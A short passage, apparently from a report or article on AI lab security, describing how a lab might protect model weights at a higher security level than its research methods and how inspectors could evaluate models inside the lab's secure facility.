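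Labs don't have to protect everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that keeps its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. That would restrict access to the weights while leaving most researchers free to talk to each other, but it would also leave the methods exposed to the state-backed hackers that level 4 is meant to stop. Government inspectors and outside evaluators could test a model inside the lab's own secure facility without needing a copy of the weights.
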